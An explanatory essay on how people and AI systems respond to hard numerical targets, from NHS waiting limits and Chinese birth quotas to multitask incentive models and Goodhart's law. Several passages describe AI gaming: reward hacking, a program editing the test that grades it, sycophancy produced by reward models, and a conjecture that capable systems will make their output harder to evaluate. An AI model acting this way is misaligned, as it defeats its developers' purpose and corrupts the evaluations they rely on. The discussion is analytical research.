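# How people and AI systems respond to hard numerical targets

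## What a hard target is and how people can respond to one

A hard target is a number that a person or organisation must reach, or must not exceed, with a reward or penalty attached. Governments use such targets to steer people they cannot watch closely. For example, a ministry can ask each hospital how many emergency patients waited longer than four hours, and dismiss managers if the number is too high. Companies similarly judge workers and departments by key performance indicators (KPIs). Developers of artificial intelligence train a system by giving it a numerical reward for some results, and its users may then set it a KPI to meet at work. In all these settings, the number can improve because the work improved or for some other reason.

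In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) explain that control by targets has three parts. Someone specifies the desired result in advance in measurable form, a monitoring system compares performance with it, and consequences follow from the comparison. Without the consequences, there is only a measure. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, make the same distinction between a measure and a target for hospitals. Any hospital has to know how long its emergency patients stay in order to run safely. A target is an external constraint that uses this measure to promote an aim, and the target and the aim can differ. New Zealand's six-hour limit on emergency stays existed to prevent unduly long waits, and nobody wanted every patient to wait six hours.

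The measured dimensions of an outcome are those that the number records, and the unmeasured dimensions are those that also matter but that it does not record. Displacement is the movement of harm or neglect from the measured dimensions to the unmeasured ones.

A target may be a floor, which the result has to reach, or a ceiling, which it must not pass. Texas created a ceiling in 2004, when it added to its school ratings a target of 8.5% for the share of pupils in special education. A quota is the portion of a larger total that an authority assigns to one unit, such as a village or a factory, and it can be either a floor or a ceiling. In China, a village's birth quota was a ceiling, while a sterilisation quota was a floor. The news site Sixth Tone reported that one village lost 6,000 yuan in funding because it fell three operations short. Floors and ceilings can go wrong in different ways,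 because a floor gives people a reason to bring things into the count and a ceiling gives them a reason to keep things out.

### Birth quotas, waiting limits and emissions caps

China's government extended the one-child policy to the whole country in 1979, with national goals of fewer than 1.2 billion people and zero population growth by 2000. Local authorities turned these goals into yearly birth quotas for villages and workplaces. *Recent dimensions and future prospects of the Chinese family planning program* (Merli, Qian and Smith, 2001) explains that they based the quotas on projected marriages and births. The quota was separate from the rule on how many children a couple could have, so in some places a couple could satisfy the rule and still find the year's quota full. Couples who had an unauthorised child faced fines. From the early 1990s, local officials who missed their targets could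 lose bonuses, promotion or their posts, according to *Illegal births and legal abortions* (Hemminki, Wu and colleagues, 2005).

In England the government set maximum waiting times for hospitals and ambulance services. The two best-known targets limited waits in accident and emergency (A&E) departments to four hours and required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. From 2001 the Department of Health published a yearly star rating for each organisation, and managers of those with poor ratings risked being publicly shamed and fired.

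An emissions cap limits the tonnes of a pollutant that a group of sources may release. In the trading schemes of the United States and Europe, public authorities set the total, and power stations and factories must hold a permit for each tonne they release or pay a penalty. China held officials as well as polluters to pollution targets by including the targets in the job evaluations of governors, mayors and heads of state-owned enterprises.

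Some targets are harder than others. Edin (2003), in *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China*, found that township leaders' contracts had three levels of target: soft targets, "hard" targets, which were mostly economic, and a few priority targets with veto power. Failing a veto target cancelled everything else a leader had achieved that year. Family planning was a veto target everywhere Edin did fieldwork, and one contract set the quota at ten births per thousand people. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Bureaucratic Incentives and Effectiveness of the One Child Policy in China*, describe the veto rule as a strict bar on promotion. England's four-hour limit for A&E, by contrast, has become softer. The official standard is still 95% of patients, but hospitals last met it nationally in 2013-14, and the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E*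 (2026) puts the figure for 2025-26 at 74.9%. NHS England now asks for 85% by 2028-29.

### The possible responses

People who set targets hope for real improvement. In the 1990s, Texas high schools at risk of the lowest official rating raised their students' exam scores. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues found in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* that those students were later more likely to hold a four-year degree and earned more at 25. Their earnings are unusually good evidence of real improvement because they did not affect the schools' ratings, so no school had a reason to manipulate them.

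Reallocation improves the measured result by taking real effort away from unmeasured work. One major English hospital met its waiting limit for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary committee's finding that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, which is probably an undercount. An authority that names a priority wants effort to move towards it, so reallocation is harmful only when the work left undone was worth more. *Incentivizing performance in health care* (Li and Evans, 2022), which catalogues 48 unintended consequences of performance management, calls the harmful kind tunnel vision.

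Bunching is an unusual concentration of results just on the acceptable side of a threshold. A chart of ambulance response times normally slopes gently downwards around eight minutes, but in some English services it had a spike at eight. Different kinds of conduct can produce bunching. Staff may hurry as the deadline nears, let cases they could have finished early run up to the limit, or record a false time. The last explanation has support in the ambulance case, where inspectors found evidence in a third of the services that staff had "corrected" times to under eight minutes.

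Selection means changing who or what is counted. When an authority publishes surgeons' death rates, a surgeon can improve their own rate by declining the riskiest patients, who may have the most to gain from an operation. When the death rate is around 2%, one extra death greatly changes a surgeon's result for the year. The evidence that surgeons in England do this was anecdotal when Bevan and Hood wrote. The Texas ceiling on special education also led to selection, and the harm there is far better documented. Chalkbeat's *Hit hardest by Texas' illegal special education cap* (2019) reports a study by the economists Briana Ballis and Katelyn Heath, in which pupils who lost their services became 52 percentage points less likely to finish high school.

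A fourth kind of evasion moves the problem to another place or time. Some English hospitals kept patients in ambulances queuing outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Critics accused some ambulance services of moving depots from the countryside to towns, where an eight-minute response is easier to achieve. Hospitals also drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. The waits recorded in those weeks were real, but they were poor evidence of waits during the rest of the year.

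Misreporting means recording a result that did not occur. In 2001 auditors reported that nine English hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments were made by junior staff following a mistaken procedure and others looked deliberate, but the figures alone were not enough to distinguish them. Hemminki and colleagues attribute false reporting of births in China to the penalties that officials personally faced.

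Tampering alters the instrument, test or checking procedure that produces the number. Examples include a factory recalibrating the sensor in its own chimney and a computer program editing the test its developers use to grade it. The closest hospital example comes from New Zealand. According to Hamblin and Shuker, staff at some hospitals there stopped the clock on patients they had neither admitted nor discharged. This could equally count as misreporting, because the categories overlap. New Zealand hospitals also discharged emergency patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, which is partly selection and partly a false record.

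Gaming, in its broad sense, means improving the number in a way that defeats its purpose, whether or not this breaks a rule. Some writers use the word more narrowly. Li and Evans apply it only to manipulated behaviour and call manipulated data "misrepresentation". When an AI system scores well on its reward or test without doing the intended task, researchers call this reward hacking. According to two maxims, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, a number usually gets distorted in these ways once people use it for control.

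### The ratchet effect

In all the responses above, people take the target as given. But an authority often bases next year's target on this year's result, which gives people a reason to hold good results back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It was familiar in the Soviet Union. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove as saying that a wise director there fulfilled the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125.

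Suppose a factory can make 125 units a year, its first target is 100, and its director earns a bonus of 1 for every unit above target. Each new target equals the previous year's output, so every extra unit adds 1 to this year's bonus but raises next year's target by 1. A director who makes 125 units every year earns 25 in the first year and nothing in the next four, because the target has risen to 125. A director who makes 105, 110, 115, 120 and finally 125 earns 5 in each of the five years, which also comes to 25. The second director makes only 575 units in total, compared with 625 for the first, and keeps some slack in case of a bad year.

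In practice, planners seldom raise a target by the full amount. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) formalised the more general case, in which the next target depends only partly on current performance and the enterprise weighs today's reward against tomorrow's harder task. An authority can escape the ratchet by setting the same target for everybody, but according to Bevan and Hood this makes results crowd more towards the target, because strong performers have no reason to stay above it. Basing targets on each unit's own past performance reduces the crowding but brings back the ratchet.

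### Two tasks and ten units of effort

A small model makes it possible to compare these effects. An agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two tasks. Each task yields the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first units achieve a lot and later ones progressively less. The total value is the sum of the two yields:

V = √e₁ + √e₂, where e₁ + e₂ = 10.

An even split is best, because whenever one task gets more effort, moving a little of it to the other gains more than it loses. Now an authority that can see only the first task sets a target for it.

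| Situation | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced agent, no target | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Balanced agent, target of 3 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Neglectful agent, no target | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| Neglectful agent, target of 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| Balanced agent forges a 3, at a cost of 1 unit | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.24 |

A target of 3 requires 9 units of effort, because output is the square root of effort. To meet it, the balanced agent only moves effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one. Output on the measured task rises from 2.24 to 3, but output on the unmeasured task falls from 2.24 to 1, so the total drops. The neglectful agent had been giving the first task 1 unit of effort, and a target of 2 raises that to 4, which corrects most of the neglect.

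A target can therefore do good or harm, depending on the agent's starting point and where the authority sets the number. For the neglectful agent, any target between 1 and 3 raises the total, with the best result at about 2.24. A target above 3 leaves the total lower than neglect did, and above 3.16 no amount of effort is enough to meet it. For the balanced agent, every target that has any effect lowers the total. Texas offers a rough parallel. The gains that Deming and colleagues found came from schools in danger of the lowest rating. Pressure to earn a higher rating brought no overall benefit, and the lowest-scoring students suffered large losses in education and earnings. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* explains that, unlike the agents in the model, the schools seeking a higher rating mainly found ways to exempt weak students from the count.

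In the last row of the table, the balanced agent spends 1 unit of effort forging a result of 3 and divides the other 9 evenly. Its total is 4.24, which is lower than with no target but higher than with honest compliance. An agent that cares about the total will therefore forge if forging takes less than 2 units of effort. At 2 units, forging and honest compliance give the same total. With a milder target of 2.5, honest compliance yields 4.44, and forging is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 0.16 units. The stricter the target, the more effort forging must take to keep the agent honest.

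Published models treat cheating less favorably. In *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020), the second activity is "window dressing", which benefits the agent but is otherwise a complete waste. A rating body concerned with welfare may therefore prefer to withhold some information. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models agents who move up through levels by improving or by gaming. When gaming is extremely easy, the designer may be unable to sustain any incentive to improve and accepts a worse outcome without one. In another case, the agent games its way up first, until its accumulated advantages make one genuine effort worthwhile.

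The fixed budget is also a simplification, though a common one; *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021) gives its agent a set amount of effort to divide as well. It rules out the possibility that people just work harder, which is what advocates of targets hope for. Effort is also not the only thing that deters people from cheating. Bevan and Hood distinguish "honest triers", who would not doctor a figure, from "reactive gamers", who share the authority's goals but will game when they have reason and opportunity. They suspect that the first group shrinks as its members see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

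Forgery also misleads the authority, a harm that the total of 4.24 leaves out. The authority sees a 3 on the first task when the true figure is 2.12. It would see the same 3 from an agent that had met the target honestly and neglected the second task, so it can't tell which happened or whether to raise or lower next year's target.

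## The view that an enforced number always distorts what it measures

Some economists and critics of public management think that enforced numbers normally produce the evasions described above. On this view, a ministry that replaces a bad target with a better one mostly changes which work people neglect. Two maxims from the 1970s, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, sum up the view. Their claims differ, though people often treat them as the same.

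### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. They wanted to control inflation, so each bank chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust explained some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist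 Marilyn Strathern.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about social programmes, argued that the more an authority relies on a social statistic for its decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt the statistic, and the more the statistic corrupts the activity it was supposed to track. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a force solves. Some burglars caught in the act got lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate, and the courts punished serial burglars less.

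Goodhart's law is about prediction. The central banks' money figures could be accurate and still stop predicting inflation. Campbell's law also covers false figures and damage to the work itself, so it better fits what happened with birth quotas and ambulance times. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and argues that some forms of it are unavoidable. Campbell was less fatalistic. He called the evidence mostly anecdotal, said that some statistics, such as the US cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant to corruption, and wanted researchers to find out why.

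### Soviet planning and "knaves and pawns"

The Soviet Union ran its state enterprises on enforced production targets for some 60 years. Planners tried several ways of measuring output, and each produced its own distortion. A nail factory with a target for weight made the largest nails it could, and one with a target for the number of nails made the smallest. People complained of poor quality from Stalin's time to Gorbachev's. Bevan and Hood add that supervisors deliberately overlooked the gaming, or even encouraged it, because their own superiors judged them by the same figures.

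This is strong evidence that distortion lasts and survives a change in the unit of measurement, but weaker evidence that targets do net harm. Bevan and Hood also point out that under this system the Soviet Union industrialised, won a world war and rebuilt afterwards, and that in 1961 its leaders felt able to challenge the United States to a race in output per head. Nobody can tell how much of that growth came from the targets, since the state was also using forced labour and moving millions of peasants into factories. It is similarly hard to tell how much the targets contributed to the later decline.

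James Gubb of the think tank Civitas made a different argument against the English health targets in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Gubb, 2009). Gubb argues that the trouble begins with the assumption that staff perform well only when directed from above. "If you treat people like knaves and pawns, they will behave like them," Gubb writes, where knaves act from self-interest and pawns wait for orders. Gubb thinks that the health service's worst problems, such as poor teamwork and badly integrated care, come from the system and its culture, and that targets made them worse. As an alternative, Gubb recommends the "lean" method that Taiichi Ohno developed at Toyota. Flinders Medical Centre in Australia was among the first to apply it to health care.

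If Gubb is right, even a perfect measure would damage people's motives. This claim is hard to test. Bevan and Hood suspected that gaming was spreading, but the studies they cite found it in 7% to 33% of organisations, and nobody had audited the whole service. Most staff may not have changed their behaviour.

### Why rewarding one task can starve another

Economists have a version of the argument that does not depend on bad motives. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

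In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The employer pays a basic wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured result. The worker then chooses how much effort to put into each task, weighing the pay against the personal cost of the effort. The worker also does some of the unmeasured task without any reward, because up to a point people like doing their jobs. The best rate for the employer to set is

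α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The C terms describe the worker's costs. The important one is C₁₂, which is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, and negative if it makes the other less costly. The denominator reduces the rate when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r). It equals 1 when the measure is perfect.

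The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort, so the numerator of the best rate is the value of extra measured work minus the value of what it displaces. Suppose an hour of either task is worth 1 and the measure is perfect. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best rate is 1. If each extra hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best rate falls to 0.5. If that displaced teaching is worth 3 an hour instead of 1, the best rate is −0.5, and the school would do better to penalise high test scores than to reward them.

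Holmstrom and Milgrom model a builder who is renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and does not mind how it is divided between punctuality and care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then draws all the builder's attention to punctuality, so the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus. This result depends heavily on the builder's indifference, because a builder who took some pride in careful work would not abandon it for a tiny bonus.

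They advise weakening the reward for measurable work when the same job includes important work that is hard to measure. They also suggest dividing the jobs, so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for a fixed wage. Fast-food chains provide some evidence for this. Franchise owners, who also own the restaurant's long-term value, kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while salaried managers of nearly identical restaurants typically got no explicit bonus.

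The model describes a commission, which pays the same amount for every unit. A hard target instead gives the whole reward for reaching one point. Someone far below the target or safely above it may have little reason to change what they do, while someone just short of it has a strong reason to. The formula shows how large a commission should be, but not where to set a target.

### The same argument applied to AI

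Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that the quality of an answer has several dimensions, that the developer's evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that the system has limited effort to spend. Effort here means computation, such as the length of the system's reasoning.

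Each dimension has a true value w to the developer, and the evaluated ones also carry a reward r. The system behaves as if it gave each dimension the following weight:

- evaluated: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unevaluated: (1 − λ)w

λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of behaviour that the evaluation drives, and the rest comes from how far the system has absorbed the developer's real purpose. Since the reward adds weight only to evaluated dimensions, the unevaluated ones always have the lowest weight in proportion to their true value. If one of them received more than its ideal share of effort, every other dimension would have to as well, and the total would exceed the budget. So the unevaluated dimensions never get more than their ideal share, and under ordinary conditions they get less.

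The two-task example from the previous section shows the size of the effect. If both tasks have a true value of 1, the first also carries a reward of 1, and λ is one half, the weights are 1 and 0.5. With square-root yields, effort divides in proportion to the squares of the weights, so the ten units split 8 to 2 instead of 5 to 5. The total yield falls from 4.47 to 4.24.

Wang and Huang divide each dimension's weight by its true value and call the result a distortion index. In the example, it is 1 for the rewarded task and 0.5 for the other. The index is useful because developers can often calculate how a reward model (the program that scores an AI system's answers in training) responds to each quality, which nobody can do for a hospital inspector. They can then predict before release which qualities the system will neglect. If the people whose ratings train the reward model can't reliably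 tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, the index for pleasing the user will be high. The theory then predicts flattery, which researchers have found.

The index is useful as a ranking, but one of the paper's rules for reading it is wrong. According to Wang and Huang, a value below 1 on an evaluated dimension means that the dimension gets too little effort. In fact, that depends on how its index compares with the others. If the reward in the example is lowered from 1 to 0.5, the first task's index becomes 0.75, but the task still gets 6.9 units of effort, well above the ideal 5, because the other task's index is even lower.

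Wang and Huang make a bolder claim about agents, AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. They conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as developers add tools. Each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with another. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, while evaluation budgets usually grow much more slowly, so the share of dimensions that the evaluation covers shrinks towards zero.

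Their assumptions do imply that coverage shrinks, but their conclusion also requires distortion to rise whenever coverage falls, which they never prove. If the weights from the first example stay the same, with one rewarded dimension, and the number of dimensions increases from 2 to 100, the loss compared with the ideal shrinks from 5% to 0.5%, because the rewarded dimension is now a small part of the total. If the reward on that dimension also grows a hundredfold, the loss is about 80%. The danger to an agent with many tools therefore depends on how much reward falls on the few things its developers check.

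Wang and Huang also consider the objection that a single overall score could cover everything. They reply that one number can control only one dimension of behaviour. But the developer's own total, V in the two-task example, is also one number, and a system that maximised it would behave ideally. A single score can therefore respond properly to every dimension, though such a score is hard to build.

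The discussion so far has assumed a fixed evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of ability, a system will start working to make its output harder to evaluate, because it gains more from this than from further honest work. Making the system more capable could then leave its developer worse off. They have only a partial argument for this conjecture.

### Distortion compared with what?

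Wang and Huang's proof compares the result with an ideal division of effort, but a government deciding whether to introduce a target needs to compare the result with what would happen without one.

Oddly, the system in this model divides its effort perfectly when nobody evaluates anything, because every dimension then has the weight (1 − λ)w, in exact proportion to its true value. Like the two-task example, the model has a fixed budget of effort, but it includes only the balanced agent, not the neglectful one. Evaluation therefore has nothing to improve. Real hospitals sometimes neglect waiting patients, and a language model that had never received any training signal would produce nothing useful. The theorem shows that partial evaluation falls short of the ideal, but it can't show that partial evaluation is worse than none.

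The economists' formula has a second exception, which applies when C₁₂ is negative. The tasks are then complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier. A teacher whose pupils can read fluently, for example, may find it easier to teach them to argue. If each hour on the measured task brought half an hour more of the unmeasured one, the best rate in the earlier example would rise from 1 to 1.5, so the employer should reward the measured task more strongly than if it stood alone. Wang and Huang accept a weaker form of this point. If the same reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, rewarding accuracy will improve coherence too. But they argue that some neglect will remain unless every unevaluated quality is perfectly tied to the evaluated ones.

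Whether two tasks compete depends on the workplace, and can change as the pressure to meet a target grows. A hospital that speeds up its blood tests helps every patient, but once it has run out of such improvements, it may have to take nurses from another ward.

### When pushing on a proxy still helps

A proxy is a measure that stands in for the real goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail under pressure.

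In the regressional variant, the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will not be the best players, though they will probably be better than a random group. In the extremal variant, pressure pushes results beyond the range in which the proxy worked. For example, a person can be so tall that walking is difficult. In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, but rewarding length yields longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial variant, somebody manipulates the proxy, as the ambulance services did when they "corrected" their response times.

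Only the last variant involves gaming by the people or systems under the target. The regressional variant affects almost every measure and best supports the word "always". It is also the mildest, since the chosen players are still better than average.

Mathematicians have worked out when an imperfect proxy becomes a serious problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and examine G in the cases where M is highest. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes.

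| Form | What happens as selection on the measure becomes extreme |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The measure stops distinguishing among the top cases, but the goal still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

How badly an enforced number distorts what it measures depends largely on how common very large errors are. Suppose that true quality and error both follow a bell curve, independently of each other, and that the error has half the spread of the quality. On average, true quality then accounts for 80% of an extreme score, so a score of 5 corresponds to a true quality of about 4, and a score of 10 to about 8. In this benign case, pushing the measure higher keeps improving true quality.

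Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are rare but far more common than a bell curve allows. True quality almost never exceeds 4, but an error of 10 occasionally occurs, so a score of 10 is nearly always an ordinary case with a huge error. Moderate selection still picks out good cases, but extreme selection mostly picks out large errors, and the average quality of the selected cases falls back towards that of the whole population. This is the weak form, in which extra selection pressure brings no improvement.

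A measure can correlate highly with a goal and still be unsafe for choosing only the very best candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed errors implies that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 is safe for choosing the top half of candidates, but not a much smaller group. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. Under their corresponding rule for errors that follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to choose roughly the best one in 50 billion.

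In support of the strong form, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so choosing the highest scores means choosing the worst cases. Targets with penalties could easily create this pattern, because the organisations with the worst true results have the most to gain from a false figure. In their example, errors with a lighter tail make the goal fall faster, so the link between the error and the goal can matter more than how extreme the errors are.

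Simulations also count against "always". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simple agents on imperfect proxy rewards in mazes and similar small worlds. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as the agents optimised the proxy harder. In the others, the hardest optimisation also gave the best true result. The percentage depends on the choice of proxies, some of which were very close to the true reward, so it does not estimate the rate in real systems.

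The effect of optimising a score also depends on the method. One way to improve a language model's answers is to generate several and keep the one with the highest score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of heavy-tailed rewards, this method avoids the severe failures that can occur when developers train the model directly on the score, even if they penalise it for straying from its original behaviour.

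*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains perhaps the strongest modern statement of the pessimistic view. It proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. Such an agent would do better to ignore the proxy. The paper also proves "Goldilocks' Law", which states that however little information is available, some proxy will improve on the present situation if the agent's abilities are limited enough.

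## The view that hard targets work and their faults can be repaired

Defenders of hard targets usually compare them with what came before, which in the English health service included waits of more than 18 months for an operation. They argue that targets get results, and that these results justify tolerating some gaming. Separately, they argue that gaming comes from faults in how an authority measures and enforces the number, so better design can reduce it.

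### Michael Barber and the delivery unit

In June 2001, a few days after winning a second term, Tony Blair asked Michael Barber to set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit. Its job was to make sure departments kept the government's main promises on health, schools, transport and crime. In *The origins and practice of delivery*, Barber describes five questions the unit kept asking each department: what it was trying to do, how it would do it, how it would know whether it was on track, what it would do if it was not, and whether the unit could help.

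The answer to the first question was a published numerical target. The answer to the second was a plan with a "trajectory", a forecast of where the figure should be at each stage before the deadline. Every quarter Blair met the responsible minister to compare the latest data with the forecast, so a department that fell behind had to explain why while there was still time to act. Barber thinks getting the policy right is only a tenth of the work. Before this system, he writes, departments tended to produce well-written policy papers and then shelve them.

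In *Daily catch-up*, Rentoul (2016) describes a class where someone asked Barber whether the 18-week limit on hospital waits had distorted clinical priorities. Barber replied, "The whole point of setting a target is to distort activity." He accepted that gaming happens, such as keeping patients in ambulances outside A&E, but thought it raised a question about the ethics of the professionals involved. *Improving government*, a review of one of his books, quotes his view that most of the perverse effects opponents predict "will never occur". The reviewer answers that people who resist a target are very likely to find ways to disrupt it. Barber's defence depends on professionals behaving ethically under pressure from the target, which Gubb doubts.

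Barber thought David Cameron's target for net immigration was badly set, because much of the figure was outside the government's control and one way to reduce it was to encourage people to leave the country. An authority can check any proposed target for the second problem by working out the easiest way to meet it and asking whether it would welcome that.

Barber himself estimated that the unit achieved 80% of what it set out to do. Conway and Howes, writing for the Institute for Government, say that departments met targets in all four policy areas. Even *Rehashing deliverology is insufficient*, a critical article in Civil Service World, accepts that the unit produced measurable gains. These judgements rest largely on the targeted figures, so they can't show how much of the improvement was real. According to Bevan, Evans and Nuti (2018), in *Reputations count*, Barber argued that pressure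 from the top can quickly move a service from "awful" to "adequate", but that excellence requires something else.

### Gwyn Bevan and public ranking

Gwyn Bevan, a professor at the London School of Economics, helped to develop England's star ratings while working at the health service's inspectorate, so he is partly defending his own work. He begins with the earlier system, in which governments rewarded failure by giving extra money to hospitals with long waiting lists. The reasoning was that staff were already doing their best, so poor results must come from a lack of resources. Bevan calls this thinking "trust and altruism".

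Star ratings reversed the incentive. Each hospital organisation received between zero and three stars, depending largely on nine key targets, most of them about waiting times. In the first year twelve organisations got no stars, and six of their chief executives were sacked.

Wales had the same health legislation as England until 1999 and similar funding. But the Welsh government published no ranking, and its managers widely believed that missing a waiting target would bring them more money. Reported waits fell sharply in England and stayed long in Wales. Both countries greatly increased spending after 2000, so extra money alone can't explain the difference.

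The comparison does not show which part of the English system mattered, because England introduced demanding targets, sackings and public rankings together. Bevan emphasises reputation in *How Did Britain Come to This?* (2023). One chief executive told Bevan that her greatest fear about losing a star was the lead story in her local newspaper that weekend.

Some evidence from elsewhere better isolates the effect of publicity. Bevan and colleagues describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which one set of hospitals received no information about their quality, another received it privately, and researchers publicised the results of a third. Only the third set made considerable efforts to improve, although bad publicity did not reduce their patient numbers. The University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’* reports that when Wales abolished school league tables, its pupils fell behind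 England's by almost two grades per student per year in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. But this finding covers only exam grades, which league tables count, so it does not show what happened to the rest of those pupils' education.

Bevan also cites New York State, which began publishing death rates for heart surgery in 1989. Over the next three years the rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41%. Part of that fall may have come from surgeons turning away risky patients. The adjustment is supposed to remove the incentive to do this, but Bevan and Hood doubted that it could.

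### How Bevan's two claims fit together

Bevan is therefore a leading defender of targets and also a co-author of the best-known account of how hospitals gamed them. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, write that nobody would want to go back to the performance of the years before targets. They also write that when an organisation reports that it has met its targets, the public can't tell which of four things has happened:

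- performance is good everywhere
- performance is good where someone measures it and unacceptably poor elsewhere
- the figures are accurate, but staff have met them in a way that defeats their purpose
- the organisation has missed the target and hidden the fact.

These claims are compatible. If a hospital cuts its long waits from 100 to 30 but reports 10, its figure is false, but its patients are still better off than before. The harder case is a hospital that shortens waits by letting other care get worse, as happened to the eye patients who lost their sight. Targets did more good than harm only if such losses were small compared with the gains, and Bevan and Hood stress that nobody had systematically checked whether they were.

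In a 2009 reply to Gubb, Bevan called Labour's targets "the worst system ever invented, except for all the others", borrowing Churchill's remark about democracy. He argued that gaming shows that organisations take targets seriously. It does, since few people would bother to falsify a figure that had no consequences, but a target can be taken seriously and still do more harm than good. Bevan also compared waiting limits to a company's need to make a profit, which a company has to meet but succeeds by pursuing other things.

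LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research, says the approach should work when a target accurately measures something important and staff cannot easily manipulate it. Policing does not meet these conditions, because its targets are only proxies for what matters. The summary says ambulance response times do meet them, although inspectors found that some times had been "corrected". A response time is easy to define, but also easy to alter if the ambulance service keeps the record. How easily staff can manipulate a target therefore depends on how the records are checked as well as on what is measured.

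### The logic of each remedy

The remedy for false figures is independent checking. English hospitals supplied much of the data used to rate them, and the government had its own reasons to welcome good results. Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic checks an "audit hole". They want an independent body to investigate whether reported gains are genuine and whether hospitals achieved them by neglecting things that are harder to measure. They also favour inspection visits over relying on statistics alone, partly because staff talk to inspectors. In nursing homes in the United States and Australia, inspectors get a useful tip-off from staff on almost every visit.

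Checking makes forgery harder, but that does not always improve the outcome. In the earlier two-task example, the balanced agent's total was 4.24 with forgery and 4.00 with honest compliance. An auditor who makes forgery too difficult therefore lowers the total, because the agent neglects the other task to meet the target. The reported number is then accurate, but the target is still too high, and an auditor who looks only at the measured task will not discover this. That is why the second half of Bevan and Hood's proposal matters.

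Unpredictable checks are meant to stop people from preparing for a known test period. A hospital that knows which week the government will measure needs extra staff only for that week, but if any week might count, it has to keep waits short all year. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, since drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Random checks can also be inexpensive, because a large penalty can deter falsification even when few records are checked. If falsifying a record is worth 1 to a hospital and the penalty is 20, falsification is not worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 5%. But unpredictable checks do little to prevent permanent changes made to meet a target, such as moving ambulance depots into towns.

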